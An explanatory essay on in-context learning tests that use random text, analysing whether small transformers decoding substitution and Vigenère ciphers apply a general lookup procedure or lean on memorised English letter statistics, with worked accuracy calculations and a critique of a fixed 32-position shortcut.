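# Testing in-context learning on random text: learned procedure or memorised statistics

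## In-context learning, random text and the question the test asks

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Researchers disagree about what lies behind it. The model may apply a general procedure to the examples, or it may lean on statistics that it memorised from its training text. A prompt that teaches a simple cipher shows why the two are hard to tell apart:

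`k t q h m e z o k t q`

The prompt alternates ciphertext and plaintext letters, with each ciphertext letter just before the plaintext letter it stands for. It has five pairs (k for t, q for h, m for e, z for o, and k for t again), followed by a lone ciphertext letter, q, which the model should decode as h. Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) used this format in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*

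A model can predict h by finding the earlier q and copying the letter that followed it. It can also predict h from the plaintext alone. The plaintext so far is t, h, e, o, t, which is how "the other" begins with the space removed, and in English the next letter is very likely to be h. A high score over thousands of such prompts is consistent with either method or a mix of the two. The test on random text therefore replaces the English plaintext with letters drawn independently and uniformly from the alphabet, so that knowing English no longer helps to predict the answer.

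### What the model does with a prompt

Language models read and predict text in units called tokens. A token is a single letter in some small models, including those that Korrapati and colleagues trained, and a word or word fragment in most large ones. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Older language models based this prediction on only the last few tokens (*In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, 2024), while neural networks can use a much longer stretch. The probability distribution that a model's training texts follow is called its training distribution. Uniformly random letters are out-of-distribution for a model trained on English because their frequencies and order differ from those of English text.

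Almost all of today's language models are transformers, networks that rely on a mechanism called attention. At each position, units called attention heads weight the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one and bring forward information from the most relevant ones. A transformer can therefore connect the second q in the prompt with the letter after the first, and some heads, called induction heads, do almost exactly that.

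The term "in-context learning" spread with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, which typically gave the model 10 to 100 worked examples of a task without updating its weights. "Learning" is a loose word for this, because the parameters stay frozen, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it, and whatever the model extracts from the five pairs is gone when the next prompt begins. Cipher prompts test in-context learning in this task-based sense, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes from a broader one, where a model learns in context whenever it predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones.

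### Two ciphers and the lookup rule

A substitution cipher replaces every letter according to a fixed one-to-one mapping of the alphabet onto itself, called the key. If the key in the opening prompt also turns l into x, the word "hello" becomes q m x x z. If π is the key, m[j] the plaintext letter at position j and c[j] the ciphertext letter there, then c[j] = π(m[j]), and decoding applies the inverse mapping, m[j] = π⁻¹(c[j]). The alphabet has 26! orderings, so there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys.

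A Vigenère cipher shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount set by a repeating keyword. The keyword letter a means a shift of 0, b a shift of 1, and so on, and a letter shifted past z wraps around to a. With the keyword "bad", the shifts for "hello" are 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, and the ciphertext is "ieomo". The two l's become different letters, and the ciphertext letter o stands for l in third place and for o in fifth. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the ciphertext letter at position j is c[j] = (m[j] + s[j]) mod 26, where m[j] is the original letter and the shifts s repeat every ℓ positions for a keyword of length ℓ. There are 26^ℓ keywords of that length.

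The simplest procedure that solves the opening prompt is the lookup rule, which finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs what followed it. Ciphertext and plaintext alternate in the prompt and share one alphabet, so an m might be the code for e or a decoded m, and the rule must search only the ciphertext positions. It then decodes a substitution cipher without error whenever the letter has already appeared in a pair, but gives no answer when the letter is new.

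On a Vigenère cipher, the same rule would match the o in fifth place of i e o m o to the o in third place and wrongly return l. This cipher repeats its shifts, so a decoder that knows the keyword has three letters must compare i with h in the first pair, infer a shift of 1, and subtract 1 from the m in fourth place to get l. This requires subtraction and keeping count of positions as well as lookup.

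### Three senses of "memorised", and one of "algorithm"

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) says that a model solves a task by memorisation if its training text contained the exact prompt with its answer, or a sequence with similar n-gram statistics (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens). Work on ciphers also needs a weaker sense of memorisation, in which the model has only stored how often each letter occurs.

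Memory of exact prompts is the easiest of these to rule out. Each prompt uses a new key drawn from 4 × 10²⁶ possibilities, so the same key will practically never appear twice, even when the plaintext is English. Stored n-grams and letter frequencies are harder to rule out, because the plaintext half of the prompt is ordinary English whatever the key, so they carry over from one key to the next.

In 1951, the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how much the statistics of English help in predicting text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, learning the right answer after each guess. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly, or 69%. Shannon also measured predictability in bits, the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify a letter. A uniformly random letter takes log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. Knowing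 the letter frequencies of English reduces this to 4.14 bits, and knowing the preceding letter as well reduces it to 3.56. Guessing from letter frequencies alone would therefore work rather poorly, and most of the 69% must have come from longer patterns such as syllables, words and phrases.

Stored knowledge of English can even replace the examples. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a transformer to decode English quotations under substitution ciphers with no example pairs. For ciphertexts of about 75 characters, more than 90% of its answers contained at most one error. They probed each layer and found that early layers relied more on letter frequencies and later layers put words together. A model that decodes English from a prompt full of pairs might therefore be making little use of the pairs, and its score would not show this.

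The rival explanation is an algorithm, which in this debate means a procedure that works on any symbols. Olsson and colleagues write the lookup rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and note that it applies "regardless of what A and B are". A table of n-grams covers only the sequences stored in it. An entry for t followed by h is of no use when the prompt pairs t with w.

### The inference from random text

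When a researcher draws the plaintext letters independently and uniformly, each letter has a probability of 1/26 whatever came before it, and "th" is as likely as "qz". There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of twenty letters, so the training text almost certainly did not contain the one drawn. It will have contained short runs from that string, but these carry no information about which letter comes next.

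Work on copying relied on the same reasoning before anyone applied it to ciphers. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), whose prompts repeat random sequences built from the 100 most common English tokens, gives the avoidance of "potential confounds from normal token statistics" as one reason for the choice. The method is still current: *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) presents a run of uniformly random tokens twice and measures how well a model predicts the repeat. Applied to the cipher, the argument goes like this:

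1. Random plaintext contains none of the statistics of English.
2. A model that owed its success to those statistics should therefore fail on random plaintext.
3. This model succeeds on random plaintext.
4. So the model has something else, namely a general procedure for decoding.

Korrapati and colleagues trained a transformer on encrypted English, tested it on random letters, and concluded that it had "internalized a general algorithm for mono-alphabetic decryption", that is, for decrypting substitution ciphers.

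The argument depends on an unstated assumption that once the English is replaced with random letters, nothing else in the prompt could help a model that lacks the procedure. But the prompt still has the same alternation of ciphertext and plaintext, the same alphabet, the same kind of cipher and a one-to-one mapping, so a plaintext letter already paired with one ciphertext letter cannot be paired with another. If all of these were present in training, the model may have learned patterns that raise its score above chance without amounting to a decoding procedure.

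A model's stored statistics can still influence its answers when the input is random. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave random lowercase strings to three small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families and asked which of 26 alphabet shifts had produced each string. Nothing in a random string favours any shift, so an unbiased model would spread its probability evenly. All three models clearly preferred some shifts, and their preferences differed. This suggests that a model's biases remain active on random text even though they can't help it find the answer, and they could well lower the score of a model whose procedure is sound.

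The step from "something else" to "a general procedure" is weaker. Removing English statistics rules out one explanation, but whatever the model uses instead could be broad or very narrow. In *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers to learn mathematical functions from examples in the prompt. The models did well on new functions of the kinds they had trained on, but failed in various ways on other kinds. The researchers suspect that in-context learning owes more to what the training data covers than to any built-in capacity to generalise. The lookup rule is also limited. It works with any letters, but it can't handle a letter that has not yet appeared, and it gives wrong answers on a Vigenère cipher. Passing on random letters shows that a model generalises across letters, but generality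 across prompt lengths, across formats and across kinds of mapping must each be tested separately.

### Both explanations in one model

There is also good evidence that models can combine the procedure with the statistics, though the argument reads as if a model must have one or the other. Niu and colleagues take success on random tokens as proof of some generalisation, but they say explicitly that memorisation can occur alongside it.

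In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) had o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that year, decode messages in which every letter had been shifted by the same number of places in the alphabet. It decoded 92% of them correctly when the answer was highly probable English and 47% when the answer was improbable. The decoding procedure is the same in both cases, so a model that only followed the procedure would score equally on each. A model that only guessed likely text would get almost none of the improbable answers right. Evidently, o1 had a working method, but its accuracy still depended partly on how probable the answer was.

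Shen and Smith's decoder mixes the two more thoroughly. It handled new ciphers after training on only about 1,500 of the 26! possible keys, which is strong evidence of a general procedure. But that procedure relies on the regularity of English. If the plaintext is random and the decoder is given no pairs, every key fits the ciphertext equally well, so no decoder could succeed. Failure on random text would therefore not be evidence that the procedure was missing.

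Simple statistics also account for a large share of what a transformer does in ordinary prediction. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built sets of rules from the n-grams of the training text and compared their top prediction for the next token with the transformer's. The predictions agreed 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. Agreement does not prove that the transformer computes its answer the same way, and a model could follow n-grams through most of a text yet switch to lookup when a passage repeats. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) traced what the weights of a two-layer transformer had learned mainly to four components. Three served learning from the prompt, and the fourth linked each token to a memorised partner. These two mechanisms competed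 during training.

A model can switch between following its examples and following stored associations within a single training run. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed models example reviews with the labels reversed, so that praise was marked "negative" and complaints "positive", and then asked them to label a new review. A reversed label meant that the model had followed the examples rather than its stored associations. The models moved back and forth between the two as training went on. A related test used simple arithmetic problems whose example answers ran 1, 2, 3, so that a model could either solve the next problem or continue the sequence with 4. OLMo3-32B, an openly released model, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Neither test used random text, but if performance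 on random text is similarly unsteady, a copy of the model saved 20 billion tokens after the one tested may give the opposite result.

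## What a lookup rule and a frequency memoriser each predict on random letters

Random text is a useful test only if each explanation predicts a definite score on it. A memoriser relies on the statistics of English and ignores the examples in the prompt, while a lookup rule uses only those examples. Real models probably fall between the two. The probabilities and accuracies here are original calculations from published letter frequencies, not measurements of any model. With short prompts, even the lookup rule scores lower on random letters than on English, although it uses no knowledge of English.

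### What a memoriser can do

The simplest memoriser stores one frequency per letter. In *English Letter Frequency Counts*, Norvig tallied 3.56 trillion letters from the words in Google's scanned books. The most common was e, at 12.49%, and the rarest was z, at 0.09%. A memoriser that always answers "e" is therefore right about one time in eight on English text.

A better memoriser stores n-grams and predicts whichever letter most often followed the last few. Shannon calculated that, counting the space as a letter, the best guess is right 18% of the time with no preceding letters and 29% with one. A person who guessed letters in 100 samples from a book, with access to frequency tables, was right 36% of the time with two preceding letters and 47% with three.

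Longer n-grams give sharper predictions, but most long sequences never occur in the training text. The usual remedy is backoff, which searches that text for, say, the last seven tokens and, if they never occurred, drops the oldest and tries again. On children's stories, Nguyen found that backoff's top prediction matched a transformer's 57% of the time. The 79% agreement mentioned earlier came from a much more flexible set of rules, which could also skip tokens or treat them as wildcards. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose output was closest to the transformer's. The 79% therefore measures how often some rule fits after the fact, and 57% is closer to the agreement a working memoriser would achieve.

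Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tracked the same dependence through training. They tried to predict the probability that a model gave to a word, using 1,418 saved copies of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their only predictors were the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. These explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, when frequency mattered most, and never less than half after roughly the first hundred training steps. The models' predictions gradually came to follow longer n-grams more than single-word frequencies, but even late in training the models gave common words more probability than the 5-grams justified.

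Such agreement is partly inevitable, since anything that predicts English well will tend to agree with English statistics. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) offers more direct evidence by identifying parameters inside transformers that are necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions, which depend only on the current token. These models evidently rely in part on stored n-grams, so a memoriser is a realistic rival explanation.

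All of this work used ordinary text. Random letters contain few long strings that a memoriser would have seen. By Norvig's counts, about 49% of all possible three-letter strings occur inside English words, but only 9% of four-letter strings and less than 1% of five-letter strings do. Backoff would usually rely on the last two or three letters, and even these would not help. If the next letter is uniformly random, any guess that ignores the examples has exactly a 1 in 26 (3.8%) chance of being right.

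### A random string shown twice

Suppose a prompt contains ten uniformly random letters and then the same ten again. A predictor that ignores the first copy must divide a total probability of 1 among all 26¹⁰ possible strings, so the probability it gives the second copy, averaged over random strings, is exactly (1/26)¹⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. A memoriser of English frequencies gives most strings a lower probability than this, because it puts most of its probability on strings that resemble English. With Norvig's single-letter frequencies, a typical random string gets only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

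A copier that detects where the repeat begins and puts 99% of its probability on each correct letter gives the whole repeat a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If it predicts the first letter only at chance, the probability falls to about 3.5%, which is still trillions of times the memoriser's. A copier that puts only half its probability on each correct letter gives the repeat a probability of about 1 in 1,000, or about 10¹¹ times the memoriser's.

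With ratios this large, a single repeat can outweigh a strong prior. A researcher might start out believing that pure n-gram memory is a million times more likely than copying. After seeing a model give one such repeat a probability of 90%, the researcher should believe that copying is more than 100 million times more likely than pure memory. But this rules out only pure memory, since a model that combines n-grams with copying would pass this test just as easily.

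The result also leaves open which copying rule the model uses. It might look for the last letter and output what followed it, or look for the last two letters together, or simply copy whatever stood ten places back. If all ten letters are different, these rules agree from the third letter of the repeat onwards. (At the second letter, the two-letter rule does not yet have an earlier match.) They come apart on a string such as:

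`w k f w p d`

When the repeat reaches the second w, a rule that matches one letter gives two candidates, k and p. A rule that matches two letters, "f w", gives only p. Copying from a fixed distance also gives p, but fails if someone inserts an extra letter between the two copies. A high average score on repeated strings can't distinguish these rules unless the strings include such cases.

The difference matters because models can learn cruder rules before finer ones. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) describes a simplified two-layer transformer trained on sequences of five symbols, where each symbol depended on the two before it. The model learned in abrupt stages separated by long plateaus. At first its predictions did not depend on the preceding symbols, and one of its attention heads learned to attend two places back only at the end of training.

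### The substitution cipher

With a substitution cipher, the prompt shows j pairs and then one more ciphertext letter to decode. The lookup rule succeeds if that letter has already appeared in a pair. Suppose that letter i makes up a share pᵢ of the plaintext and that letters are independent of one another. The next letter is then i with probability pᵢ, and none of the j earlier letters was i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ʲ. Summing over the alphabet gives the chance that the next letter is new, and the accuracy of lookup is whatever remains:

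accuracy of lookup = 1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ʲ

For uniformly random letters, every pᵢ is 1/26 and the formula simplifies to 1 − (25/26)ʲ. After one pair, lookup decodes the next letter 3.8% of the time on random text and 6.6% on English, where letters repeat more often. The formula is exact for random text but approximate for English, because neighbouring letters in English are not independent.

The table gives the accuracy of several decoders, using Norvig's frequencies for English. The last two rows include guesses at letters that have not yet appeared.

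| Decoder | Plaintext | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "e" | English | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Always answers "e" | Random | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lookup only | English | 46.8% | 89.5% | 96.4% |
| Lookup only | Random | 32.4% | 85.9% | 98.0% |
| Lookup, then best guess from letter frequencies | English | 56% | 93% | 98% |
| Lookup, then best guess | Random | 36.3% | 89.7% | 99.6% |

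The choice of frequency table makes little difference. Emory University's *Letter Frequencies in English* gives 46.5%, 89.5% and 96.6% for lookup on English.

Lookup accuracy at first rises more slowly on random letters than on English, because a few common letters make up much of English text. After ten pairs, there is a 74% chance that e has appeared in English text, but only a 32% chance that any given letter has appeared in random text. The rule needs 12 pairs to pass 50% accuracy on English and 18 on random letters. The two accuracies meet at about 70 pairs, when both are near 94%, and after that lookup does better on random letters. This is because English has rare letters that take a long time to turn up, and random text has none. After 100 pairs of English, there is still a 91% chance that z is missing.

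The early disadvantage would arise with any language. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) studied the chance that the next item drawn from a collection is of a kind not yet seen, which is the sum in the formula. They proved that if there are n kinds and at most n draws, this chance is highest when all kinds are equally common. So with up to 26 pairs, uniformly random letters are the hardest text for a lookup rule.

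Korrapati and colleagues found that their model needed more pairs on random letters than on English to reach the same accuracy. For most of the range, a lookup rule with no knowledge of English would also need more pairs on random letters, so this finding alone is not evidence that the model relies on English.

### Guessing the letters that have not appeared

An ideal decoder, meaning a hand-written program that makes the best use of the information it has, would also guess when a ciphertext letter is new. The mapping is one-to-one, so the decoder can rule out every plaintext letter that has already appeared. If D different letters have appeared, 26 − D remain, and in random text all of them are equally likely. The next letter is new with probability (26 − D)/26, and the guess is then right with probability 1/(26 − D). Multiplying the two gives 1/26 whatever the value of D, as long as at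 least one letter is missing. The accuracy of the ideal decoder on random text is therefore:

1 − (25/26)ʲ + (1/26) × (the probability that at least one letter is still missing)

With ten pairs, at least one letter is certainly missing, so guessing adds the full 3.8 percentage points. With 100 pairs, the probability that any letter is missing falls to about 42%, so guessing adds only 1.6 points.

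On English, a decoder that uses letter frequencies should choose the most common letter that has not yet appeared. This adds about 9 points at ten pairs. A decoder that also used which letters tend to follow one another would do better, so the 56% in the table is not the limit on English.

Korrapati and colleagues compared their model with two lookup decoders. When a letter was new, one answered with a space, which was always wrong, and the other guessed the most common English letter not yet used. The second decoder falls short of the ideal on English because it ignores neighbouring letters, but it is ideal on uniformly random text, where preferring e to z does no harm because all unused letters are equally likely.

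With ten pairs, a decoder that makes the best possible use of lookup and letter frequencies falls from 56% on English to 36% on random text. About 14 of those 20 points are lost because fewer letters have appeared, which would hurt a lookup rule just as much. The other 6 or so are lost because English letter frequencies no longer help. A reader who saw only the two scores could easily mistake the whole drop for a sign of memorisation.

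Scoring new letters separately from those that have already appeared avoids much of this confusion. The model should perfectly decode any letter that has already appeared, whether the text is random or English, so errors there mean that the procedure failed or that the model's expectations about English overrode it. For new letters after ten pairs, the best possible accuracy averages 5.7% on random text, while guessing by frequency gets about 18% on English.

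Small differences also take a large sample to detect. At ten random pairs, lookup alone and the ideal decoder are only 3.8 points apart. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a model's score is about 1.5 points, small enough to tell the two apart most of the time. With 100 prompts, it is almost 5 points, too large to detect the difference reliably.

### The Vigenère cipher

The Vigenère cipher makes the gap between English and random text starker, because the prompt can contain many pairs and still reveal nothing about the next letter. In the earlier example, where the keyword "bad" turned "hello" into "ieomo", the first two pairs reveal the first two shifts, 1 and 0. The third ciphertext letter is o. A shift of 3 would make the plaintext letter l, a shift of 10 would make it e, and a shift of 0 would leave it as o. If the keyword is uniformly random, all 26 shifts are equally likely,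 and the first two give no hint of the third. (Keywords that were English words would give a hint, since their letters are related.)

Smart, in *Cryptography*, proves the general result, which is due to Shannon. If every letter gets its own uniformly random shift, the ciphertext reveals nothing about the plaintext. For any plaintext letter m and ciphertext letter c, exactly one shift turns m into c, and that shift has probability 1/26. Every c is then equally likely overall, also with probability 1/26, and Bayes' rule gives:

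P(m | c) = P(m) × (1/26) ÷ (1/26) = P(m)

If a Vigenère cipher has a random keyword, seeing the ciphertext from the first pass through the keyword does not change the probability of any plaintext letter.

No method can therefore beat 1/26, or 3.8%, on random letters until the relevant part of the key has been revealed. Korrapati and colleagues used a 32-letter keyword in their main Vigenère experiments. For a decoder that knows this length, the best possible accuracy on random text is 3.8% with 31 pairs and 100% with 32. On English text, always answering "e" scores about 13% during the first pass, and a predictor that uses the preceding letters can score several times more.

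Here the whole gap between English and random text before the 32nd pair comes from knowledge of English, whereas with the substitution cipher most of the early gap came from lookup. Even so, we can't tell from the gap before the 32nd pair whether the model has learned to decode, because no decoding procedure could help at that stage.

If the decoder isn't given the length of the keyword, it has to infer it from when the shifts start to repeat. Suppose the keyword has 16 letters and the decoder is told only that every length from 4 to 32 is equally likely. After 18 pairs, the 17th shift matches the first and the 18th matches the second. The probability of both matches happening by chance is 1 in 26², or 1 in 676. Allowing for all the other possible lengths, the probability that the keyword has 16 letters is then about 98%. So an ideal decoder needs only a couple of pairs beyond the first pass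 through the keyword, and a model that needs many more isn't using all the information in the prompt.

Interpreting a drop in accuracy on random text therefore requires comparing the model with an ideal decoder on the same text, with the same number of pairs. On a substitution cipher, a model that scores 56% on English and 36% on random letters after ten pairs has done as well on the random letters as any decoder could. A model that scores 90% on random letters after 100 pairs is still making mistakes that simple lookup would avoid.

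## A transformer trained on English ciphers and tested on random letters

Korrapati and colleagues trained small transformers on encrypted English, then tested them alongside hand-written decoders on encrypted English and encrypted random letters. In other tests, they changed the length of the keyword. The models did well on random letters, but one trained on Vigenère ciphers with 32-letter keywords failed completely when the keyword had 20 letters.

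### A small model that has seen only ciphers

The design comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022). They drew a new random mathematical function for every prompt, showed the model input-output pairs, and had it predict the output for one more input. Korrapati and colleagues kept the architecture, a small version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and replaced the functions with ciphers.

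The model's vocabulary is the 26 lowercase letters. The plaintext came from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, from which the researchers removed spaces, punctuation and digits. They encrypted a passage with a new key for every prompt. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 64 prompts each, or 1.28 million prompts. Only the predictions of plaintext letters counted toward the loss.

Training a model from scratch lets researchers know what it could have memorised. This one had seen only English web text and random keys. Each correct answer was both the decoded letter and the next letter of an English passage, so training rewarded knowledge of English wherever the pairs did not determine the answer.

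In an earlier experiment with ciphers, *Learning the Enigma with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Greydanus, 2017) trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on uniformly random letters so that memorised n-grams could not help. Because the training text contained no English, the experiment can't show what a model learns when it could exploit English statistics. Korrapati and colleagues trained on English and tested on random letters, so their model could have relied on either memorised statistics or a learned procedure.

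### What the number of keys rules out

Korrapati and colleagues argue that their model's success with substitution ciphers cannot come from memorised prompts, because each prompt used a new key out of 26!, or about 2⁸⁸, possible keys. The probability of even one repeat among 1.28 million random keys is indeed tiny, at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A model might still do well by using a stored key that resembles the new one. Garg and colleagues tested this possibility with linear functions, each defined by 20 numbers. Their model was trained on 32 million of these functions, and even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new function. After 40 examples, the model's error was below 0.001.

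Two random cipher keys agree on one letter of the alphabet on average, and the closest of 1.28 million keys would typically agree with a new key on about nine of the 26 letters. A model that decoded with this closest key would get about 35% of random letters right, however many pairs the prompt contained, whereas looking up each letter in the prompt's pairs gets 98% right after 100 pairs.

So the model did not succeed by storing keys. But it could still have stored the statistics of English, which are the same under every key. Only a change of plaintext can show how much the model relies on them. (The number of different keys in training matters for another reason, since Shen and Smith found that their decoder became more accurate as it rose.)

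### Substitution ciphers on random letters

On English, the model's accuracy rose with the number of pairs about as fast as that of the two lookup decoders, and stayed slightly above both. A model that only copied from the pairs could not have beaten the plain lookup decoder. The other decoder also guesses the most common unused letter, which is the best possible use of single-letter frequencies. If the model's small lead over this decoder is real, it probably came from statistics on which letters tend to follow one another.

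Korrapati and colleagues then drew the plaintext letters uniformly at random. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of both decoders, though the model needed more pairs than on English to reach the same level. They report these results only as curves, so the exact size of any gap is uncertain.

The earlier calculations showed that a lookup rule's accuracy would also rise more slowly on random letters, and that no decoder could do better there than the one that guesses unused letters. A model that performs almost as well as that decoder has little room to improve. A model that had only memorised English would have stayed at 3.8% accuracy however many pairs it saw. The result is good evidence that the model had learned to look letters up, and that its lookup works on text that looks nothing like English.

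Korrapati and colleagues conclude that this amounts to "a general algorithm" for decrypting substitution ciphers. They are right in one sense, because lookup is nearly all that the task requires once the prompt contains enough pairs. But they changed only the plaintext. Every prompt still began with a ciphertext letter and alternated strictly between ciphertext and plaintext. A model that recognised ciphertext by its odd-numbered positions would pass this test, and it might fail if the prompt began with one stray letter.

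The curves also show little about how the model treats letters that have not yet appeared. Suppose it looked up every familiar letter correctly and answered "e" for every new one, even when "e" was already matched to another letter. After ten random pairs, its score would be only about one percentage point below the ideal, which is hard to see on a graph. Researchers would have to score the new letters separately to find out whether the model has learned that the key is one-to-one.

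### Vigenère ciphers with a 32-letter keyword

Korrapati and colleagues trained another model on English under Vigenère ciphers, with a new random 32-letter keyword for each prompt. They again compared it with two hand-written decoders, which are given the keyword length and work out each shift from the pairs. Until a shift can be worked out, one decoder outputs a space, which is always wrong, and the other outputs "e".

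On English, the model did better than both decoders before it was given 32 pairs. No decoding procedure can help at that stage, so the whole advantage must come from patterns in English. Letter frequencies, which Korrapati and colleagues credit, are not enough to explain it. When the shift is unknown, the best guess from letter frequencies is always "e", and one of the decoders already guesses that. The model must also have used something else, most likely the plaintext letters just before the one it had to predict.

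On random letters with fewer than 32 pairs, the model lost its advantage and did about as well as the decoder that answers "e", which is right one time in 26. No method could have scored higher. Korrapati and colleagues call this a significant drop, which is true compared with English. At 32 pairs, when every shift had appeared once, the model's accuracy jumped to 100%.

These two results separate the model's knowledge of English from its decoding procedure much more clearly than the substitution cipher could. A substitution cipher's key is revealed gradually by the pairs, so both lookup and knowledge of English can contribute to accuracy for a long stretch. With a 32-letter Vigenère keyword, any accuracy above 3.8% before the 32nd pair comes from knowledge of English, and any accuracy above 3.8% on random letters after that pair comes from the decoding procedure.

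Random text contains the letter z more than 40 times as often as English does, so to get a perfect score the model must have decoded z as reliably as e, despite having had far less practice with it. Its training on English did not make it less accurate on improbable text either. Once it had 32 pairs, the small cipher model did as well on random letters as on English, whereas OpenAI's o1, a vastly larger model, did much worse on shifted messages when the answer was improbable English.

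The task also takes arithmetic as well as lookup. If the model gets the shift from the pair 32 places back, then in the notation used earlier:

m[j] = c[j] − (c[j−32] − m[j−32]) mod 26

The model had therefore learned to combine three letters from the prompt by modular arithmetic, whatever the letters were. But a model could find the right earlier pair in at least two ways. It could work out from the prompt how often the shifts repeat, or it could always go back 32 pairs because this was correct throughout training. Both methods give the same answers on 32-letter keywords.

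### Changing the length of the keyword

Korrapati and colleagues next gave the same model keywords of 16 and 20 letters. With 16 letters, it needed 32 pairs to reach high accuracy, whereas a decoder built for that length needs only 16. With 20 letters, its accuracy stayed near chance even with additional pairs.

They suggest that the model is biased towards a 32-position pattern and must see several cycles of a shorter keyword before it can infer all the shifts. The need for several cycles would explain the delay with 16-letter keywords, but not the failure with 20-letter ones. Forty pairs contain two full cycles of a 20-letter keyword, just as 32 pairs contain two full cycles of a 16-letter one.

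A simple rule of reusing the shift from 32 positions back would produce both results. This explanation is an inference from the two tests. Korrapati and colleagues say the model overfitted to the 32-letter structure, but they do not propose this rule or look for it inside the model.

The rule works whenever the keyword length divides 32. As a smaller example, suppose a model always reuses the shift from four positions back. With the keyword "ba", the shifts run 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, so the reused shift is always right. With "bad", they run 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, 3, 1, 0, so it is always wrong.

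A 16-letter keyword completes exactly two cycles in 32 positions, so the rule gives the right shift as soon as there are 32 pairs to look back over. A 20-letter keyword is 12 letters into its second cycle after 32 positions, so the rule takes the shift from a different position in the keyword. That shift is correct only if both positions hold the same letter. For a random keyword, the chance of this is 1 in 26, the same as for a blind guess.

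| Keyword length | A decoder that infers the length | A rule that reuses the shift from 32 back | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 letters | 100% soon after 32 pairs | 100% from 32 pairs | 100% from 32 pairs |
| 16 letters | 100% soon after 16 pairs | 100% from 32 pairs | High accuracy, but only after 32 pairs |
| 20 letters | 100% soon after 20 pairs | 3.8% after 32 pairs | Near chance, however many pairs |

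A 16-letter keyword written twice is a 32-letter keyword, so any method that works for every 32-letter keyword must also work for a 16-letter one. The 16-letter result therefore doesn't fully support Korrapati and colleagues' conclusion that the model can generalise to shorter keywords if it has enough pairs. Of the two tests, only the 20-letter one required the model to handle a new kind of repetition.

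The explanation predicts that, after 32 pairs, the model will succeed with keywords of 2, 4 or 8 letters and fail with keywords of 31, 33 or 64. With 20-letter keywords, its answers should be off by the same sequence of amounts every 20 letters, because the difference between the wrong shift and the right one depends only on the position in the keyword. A model without a consistent rule would make irregular mistakes. However, these tests would not distinguish between all rules built around the number 32. For example, a model would give the same results if it numbered the pairs from 1 to 32 repeatedly and looked up the last pair with the same number.

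### Why training would favour a fixed distance

Every keyword in training had 32 letters. Going back 32 pairs was always correct, so working out the keyword's length from the prompt could not have improved the model's predictions.

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation in a simpler task. Each sequence contained the same marker token twice, surrounded by random filler, and after the second marker the model had to repeat whatever had followed the first. In training, the filler before the first marker was always as long as the filler between the two. A model could search for the first marker, or it could calculate the marker's position from the length of the sequence alone.

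Kawata and colleagues proved that, under a simplified training method, a one-layer transformer learns to search if the filler lengths in training vary enough, and otherwise relies on position. This is because each filler length strengthens a different link between positions, while all of them strengthen the same link between the marker and the token after it. Varying the lengths therefore makes each positional link weaker. Both methods can be perfect on sequences like those in training, but the positional one fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length. A three-layer transformer trained with a standard method showed the same trend, although the change was more gradual.

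Random filler did not prevent the positional shortcut, because the shortcut doesn't depend on what the filler is. Similarly, if the cipher model always goes back 32 pairs, random letters cannot expose this, because changing the letters doesn't change the distance. A procedure can work for every possible string of letters and still fail when the keyword is a few letters shorter. Passing the random-letter test was a real achievement, but it was only evidence that the model could handle unfamiliar sequences of letters.

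Divisibility also seems to matter in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues trained transformers to continue strings of digits that repeated every 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 or 10 places, then tested them on other periods. One model used absolute position codes, which give every place in the sequence its own label, as GPT-2 does. It generally did poorly on new periods but got about 80% of the digits right when the period was 2. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the even periods in its training. A string that repeats every 2 places also repeats every 4, 6, 8 and 10, much as a 16-letter keyword also repeats every 32 letters.

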